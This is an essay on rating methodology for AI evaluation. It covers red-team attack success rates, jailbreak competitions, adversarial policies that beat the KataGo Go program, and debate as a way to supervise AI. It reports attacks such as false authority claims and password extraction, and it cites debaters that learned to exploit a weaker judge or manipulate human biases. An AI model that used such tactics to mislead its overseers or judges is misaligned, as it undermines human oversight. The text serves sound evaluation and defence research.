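The Bradley-Terry curve also applies to red-team success rates, except that attackers face only models, not each other. Suppose an expert succeeds in 50% of attacks on model A and 75% of attacks on model B, while a novice succeeds in 10% of attacks on B. The expert's odds of success are three times as high against B as against A, so A is the more robust model. Comparing only the expert's rate against A with the novice's rate against B would make A look much weaker. The novice's odds against B are 1 to 9, so under Bradley-Terry they should be 1 to 27 against A, a success rate of 3.6%.

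The adjustment was possible only because the expert tried both models. If no chain of shared attackers connects two models, a fit can't separate the models' robustness from their attackers' skill, just as it can't rank players across pools that never play each other. The 2026 competition probably had enough overlap. With 464 participants and around 145 attackers per model, the average participant tried about four of the 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues don't report such a fit, but their records should allow one.

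Adjusting for task difficulty doesn't change the ranking when every competitor faces every task equally often. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark, each AI agent attempted all 250 tasks four times, and the Rasch ratings ranked the agents in the same order as the plain success rates. Fixed prompts can also serve as the attacker. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses a reference panel of models to estimate each prompt's difficulty, and *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) tests a Rasch fit as one way to predict a new model's success rate from a few prompts.

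There is some evidence that attack success rates follow a curve of roughly this shape. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. For most targets, success followed an S-shaped curve based on the gap between the two models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their scores, so general capability is an unreliable substitute for measured robustness, even if the curve fits well.

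A single robustness rating can also hide opposite weaknesses. Jain and colleagues ran extra battles in two scenarios where they had noticed large differences. When the task was to protect a password, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 battles and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3 of 60. When attackers made false claims of authority, they beat Claude in none of 60 and Gemini in 26 of 60. Separate ratings for each scenario would solve this but require many more battles.

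The Rasch model is least suitable for the worst case. Suppose the three attackers from the earlier example have attacked many other models, and typically succeed 2%, 5% and 10% of the time. Against model A, the first two succeed at their usual rates, but the third has found an unusual weakness and succeeds 90% of the time. If all three make the same number of attempts, the fitted robustness matches the total number of successes, but it predicts individual rates of about 15%, 32% and 50%. This greatly overstates the danger from the first two attackers and understates the danger from the third. More attempts by the same attackers would make the rating more precise without correcting these predictions.

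### Panels, budgets and random assignment

The simplest way to make results comparable between models is to fix a panel of attackers and have each one face every model. Amazon did this in a 2025 tournament for ten university teams. *Amazon Nova AI Challenge* (2025) describes five teams that built automated attackers and five that built coding assistants. Czech Technical University in Prague's *AlquistCoder team competes in Amazon Nova AI Challenge* reports that every defending team met every attacking team. Plain success rates were therefore comparable, but they measured average performance against five student teams, which may be much weaker than the best attackers elsewhere.

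A fixed panel of attackers who can adapt is much more useful than a fixed list of attacks. When Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful series of attacks, the attacks worked again 67% of the time on the model they had originally worked on, but only 12% of the time on the other two models. A list of old attacks can therefore make a new model look robust only because nobody has attacked it directly yet.

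This may have helped Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the 2026 competition. It failed against 16% of the competition's saved attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At most 369 of the 2,679 attacks came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those had worked on it again, it would have failed against about 36% of the rest, so they don't explain the whole gap. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more robust against old attacks, but the comparison doesn't measure how it would do against people trying to beat it.

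Any comparison of attackers needs equal budgets, including a comparison between a varied panel and a single attacker. Jain and colleagues found that three attackers together produced 25 different successful inputs against Claude Opus 4.6, while the best attacker alone produced 15. But the three had 315 battles between them, and the best attacker had only 105. At the same rate, that attacker would have won about 45 of 315 battles, so the higher total doesn't show that variety helped. The figures do show that the measured success rate depends on the choice of attacker, since the average against Claude was 7.9% and the best attacker's rate was 14%. The 14% is probably a little high because it is the best of three noisy results.

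Random assignment prevents attackers from choosing easy models and, with enough attackers, gives each model a similar mix of attacker skill. If attackers start with a random model but can then switch freely, these benefits last only for the first few attempts. However, strict assignment is less suitable for measuring what the strongest attacker can achieve, because an expert who finds a promising weakness may have to move to another model instead of pursuing it.

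A large competition could use both methods in turn. If each of 464 participants made 100 attempts on each of three randomly assigned models, each model would receive about 10,700 attempts on average. This would use roughly half of the attempts made in the 2026 competition, and participants could use the rest on any model they liked. The organisers could calculate average success rates from the assigned attempts and use the unassigned ones to look for the worst case. They would probably have to pay people for completing their assignments as well as for successes, since participants who gave up early on the hardest models would bring back the bias that random assignment was meant to remove.

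## Debates and games between models

The organisers of a red-team contest have to find and pay their attackers, but a developer testing a model at a game or in debate can use *self-play*, in which the model competes against copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play supplies as many opponents as the developer can run, all of about the right strength. Developers can also measure progress by counting how often each new version beats the last. But these opponents tend to have the same habits and blind spots as the model.

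Suppose each new version of a program beats the one before it 64% of the time, a lead of 100 Elo points. After five versions, the developer would calculate a gain of 500 points. But if 80 of every 100 points come from exploiting mistakes that only the previous version makes, the program has gained only 100 points against other opponents. The fifth version would beat an outside opponent level with the original 64% of the time, rather than the 95% that a 500-point lead implies. More games between versions would only confirm the 500 points, so the developer needs *cross-play*, meaning games against opponents of a different origin, to find the error. A milder form of the problem appears in Arena's votes, where results between versions of one model are more one-sided than their results against other models imply.

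*StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) uses cross-play to score language models on the programs, or bots, they write for the video game StarCraft: Brood War. Ten models each write five bots, with an hour for each bot. Every bot plays six games against every other bot, including nine established bots by human programmers and three simple demonstration bots. A model's score is based on its expected win rate against those 12 outside bots, averaged over its five bots so that one lucky bot can't determine the score. But during the hour, models can practise against what appear to be the same 12 bots, so a high score may partly reflect tuning to those particular opponents.

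### KataGo and the players trained to beat it

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, learned by self-play. Its strength depends on how far it searches before each move. This is usually measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it considers. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated its rating with 512 visits at about 4500, on a scale where the best human was rated 3845. They based this estimate on a chain of results between programs, starting with one that had won all 20 of its games against four top professionals.

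Researchers trained *adversaries*, players whose only purpose was to beat the Go program KataGo. Each adversary played against frozen copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions and moving to stronger ones as it improved. It learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights.

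One adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. Wang's team blocked this strategy by restricting when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary the same way. The new adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

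This "cyclic" adversary used 600 visits per move. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a clearly superhuman setting, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million, which can take over an hour per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary that beat KataGo lost to human amateurs. Its 97.3% score against KataGo corresponds to an Elo lead of 623 points, so a rating based on those games alone would put the adversary above 5,100, more than 1,200 points ahead of the best human. No set of ratings can fit all the results, because KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

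KataGo's rating of 4500 could be about right as a measure of performance against professionals and ordinary programs, but it doesn't predict how KataGo will do against an opponent that has specialised in beating it. Adding such an opponent to the pool wouldn't make the problem obvious, because a program that wins 99% of its games against each of 19 ordinary opponents and 3% against the specialist still averages 94%.

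### What later defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's training run started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network using 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks and two other defences. For one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the other, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. The table shows how adversaries trained for each target performed. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI.

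| Target | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries and their training budgets differed. The 91% came from a new kind of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. The attacks in the other rows are all variations on the ring, which human players can easily learn to avoid.

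The nine-round experiment shows most clearly how choosing one's own opponents can produce misleading results. With enough search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games against the attackers it had trained on, which would look excellent on a leaderboard. Tseng and colleagues then trained an attacker that had played no part in the nine rounds, using less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. The defence therefore made attacks harder, but a different attacker was needed to show how vulnerable the program remained.

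None of the defences withstood newly trained adversaries, though the tests don't cover networks released after May 2024. Because the transformer program had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause. A program that plays only opponents with the same strength and reasoning as its own may explore too little, and two copies with the same blind spot won't exploit it.

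### Opponents, sides and questions in debate

Researchers have proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, human or AI, picks one.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Each question had one correct answer and one plausible wrong one. The researchers made 20 debaters from four language models, for example by having a model write several drafts and present the most persuasive. A Swiss-style tournament gave each debater four opponents, so 40 of the 190 possible pairs met. GPT-4-Turbo judged the debates, and the researchers fitted Elo ratings to the win rates.

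All 20 debaters were variants of the same four models, so the ratings measure persuasiveness against a narrow set of opponents. Weak opponents can also make falsehoods look persuasive. When Khan and colleagues examined debates that human judges got wrong, the most common cause was a weak argument from the debater with the correct answer, usually a poor choice of quotations, so a better opponent might have won the same debate.

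The side a debater argues also affects its win rate. Suppose the correct answer wins 70% of debates between equally skilled models. A debater that argues for the correct answer in 80% of its debates will win 62% of them, which looks like an 85-point Elo lead. Letting debaters choose their sides could cause a similar bias. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested models on subjective questions and found that they argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs.

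Khan and colleagues had each pair of debaters swap answers and averaged the two win rates. They also showed the judge each debate twice, reversing the order of the debaters the second time. Swapping answers removes the advantage of an easier side, but averaging shrinks the measured gap between debaters. Suppose A is 100 points stronger than B, and arguing for the correct answer is worth 200 points. A wins 85% of debates with the correct answer and 36% with the wrong one. The average is 60%, which corresponds to a lead of only 74 points. The researchers also calculated separate ratings for the two sides, which avoids this problem.

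The choice of questions can change the ranking even when sides are balanced, just as the mix of prompts can in a blind vote. Which debater is stronger might depend on whether the story contains a decisive quotation. In the 2024 experiment, debaters could show the judge verified quotations. Khan and colleagues caution that without such evidence, a debater could invent a story to fit the wrong answer.

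### Winning debates and reaching true answers

A debater's win rate measures how often it persuades the judge. To find out whether debate helps judges reach true answers, Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model argue against each other. Each copy wins half the time overall, so the win rate is uninformative, but the share of debates won by the correct answer is the judge's accuracy. On their rating scale, it should be

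accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((F − T)/400))

where T is the model's rating when it argues for the true answer and F its rating when it argues for the false one. Accuracy depends on the gap between T and F, while a debater can win more by raising either.

Suppose model X has an Elo rating of 200 when it argues for the correct answer and 0 when it argues for the incorrect one, while model Y has ratings of 250 and 200. If they debate each question twice, switching sides, Y beats X about 65% of the time. But a judge would be right 76% of the time when two copies of X debate, and only 57% of the time when two copies of Y do. Training X to become more like Y would raise its win rate but make the judge less accurate.

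The 2024 experiment had a more encouraging result. Debaters with higher ratings had a larger gap between T and F, and judges were more accurate when copies of those debaters debated each other on a separate set of questions. With strong debaters, GPT-4-Turbo as judge was right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and answers. In *consultancy*, however, where a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate.

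Later experiments also favour debate over consultancy. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

True answers don't always have a large advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were equally persuasive when arguing for true and false claims if people started with low confidence. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. The advantage of arguing for the truth was also smaller for language models than for human persuaders, possibly because the models were more persuasive in general. Each conversation involved only one model, and an opponent might have exposed some of the falsehoods.

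An opposing debater doesn't always prevent a judge from being misled. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes debates that researchers manipulated to exploit common errors of human judgement. Judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time. In the 2024 experiment, by contrast, human judges were right 94% of the time in one form of debate when they were at least 75% confident. A judge's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for checking accuracy, especially when debaters may be manipulative.

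The outcome of a debate depends as much on the judge as on the debaters. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports this difference between human and AI judges, and cites an experiment that trained debaters against a weaker AI judge. The judge became more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit its flaws. A method that works on average may still do worse as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games, in which debate had the highest success rate at a given Elo gap, but success in all four fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

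Win rates are still useful for finding persuasive debaters, and they can be calculated without an answer key. To learn whether debate leads to true answers, an evaluator should measure accuracy directly, using questions that have known answers and resemble the intended use.

### How Kaggle Game Arena sets its matches

Kaggle Game Arena, a leaderboard for language models that play games, opened in August 2025 with a chess knockout between eight models. The winner of the knockout meets only three of its seven possible opponents, and which three depends partly on the bracket. Google therefore promised in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* to base the official rankings on an all-play-all system with over 100 matches per pair. Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying that the first chess ranking used at least 40 per pair. If few games are drawn, 40 games between equal models give a margin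 of error of about 108 Elo points, compared with 68 for 100 games.

Full schedules become expensive as the organisers add models and games. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, describe the newer system, which covers ten games. Within each game, every pair starts with the same target number of matches. The scheduler regularly fits Bradley-Terry ratings and calculates its confidence that it has the two models in the right order:

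confidence = Φ(estimated gap / standard error of the gap)

Φ converts the ratio into a probability, which is 50% when the estimated gap is zero. The pair keeps its full target up to 95% confidence, and above that the target falls towards zero. If only direct games counted, a 100-point gap would typically reach 95% after about 35 games and a 20-point gap after about 820. The scheduler avoided about 62% of matches. A lucky run can make it stop a pairing too early, but it can resume the pairing if other results later lower its confidence.

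The organisers have each pair of models play in both orders, much as debate experiments swap sides. This is essential in Four in a Row, where the first player can always force a win. In games that involve chance, they can also repeat the same random setup with the models' seats reversed.

Plomecka and colleagues compute the overall ranking by fitting one set of ratings to all ten games, weighted so that each game counts equally. Within a game, however, pairs of models that are hard to separate play more matches and so count for more. If the results don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the inverse weighting of pairs described earlier would be an easy way to correct this.

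The choice of games affects the ranking much as the choice of questions does in debate. Google DeepMind helps run the Game Arena leaderboard and also enters its own models, two of which led the chess and Werewolf rankings in February 2026 (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). That is no evidence of bias, and Google has published the software that runs the games. But outsiders should be able to see how the ranking changes when they leave out a game or weight the games differently, and they can do this because each game's results are available separately.

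The pool of opponents also limits what the ratings mean. They compare language models only with one another, and Google acknowledged at the launch that specialised chess programs would beat them all. The regular schedule does not include opponents trained to exploit a particular model either.

### Choosing opponents from outside

Swapping sides is the easiest fix and should be standard in debates and in any game with unequal roles. It doubles the number of matches but needs no new opponents. Cross-play is the best check on progress in self-play, and even a few outside opponents can show whether a claimed gain of 500 points is closer to 100.

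Outside opponents are less useful if they were all trained in the same way. Several other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, shared KataGo's weakness with rings of stones, so a tournament among them could easily have missed it. Without further training, the cyclic adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the method from game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. The field should therefore include opponents trained in different ways and, where possible, people.

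Evaluators should also hold some opponents back so that developers can't train or tune against them. StarSkirmish could score models against bots that weren't available for practice. Held-out opponents give a fairer estimate of average performance, but a small panel of them could still fail to expose a weakness as unusual as KataGo's. They also need replacing from time to time, because developers can study any opponent whose games are public.

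Finding such a weakness usually takes an opponent trained for the purpose. Of the four fixes, only this one addresses the worst case directly, but it also requires the most resources. In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defender. Attackers also need to play the target many times, and an outside evaluator may lack the money or permission to do this with a commercial model.

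As in red-team tests, failing to find a successful attack is only weak evidence that a model is safe. Three of the intermediate KataGo versions seemed to resist the attackers trained against them, but the final attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck during training. Evaluators should therefore publish a trained adversary's win rate separately from the model's ordinary rating, along with the adversary's training budget and access to the model.
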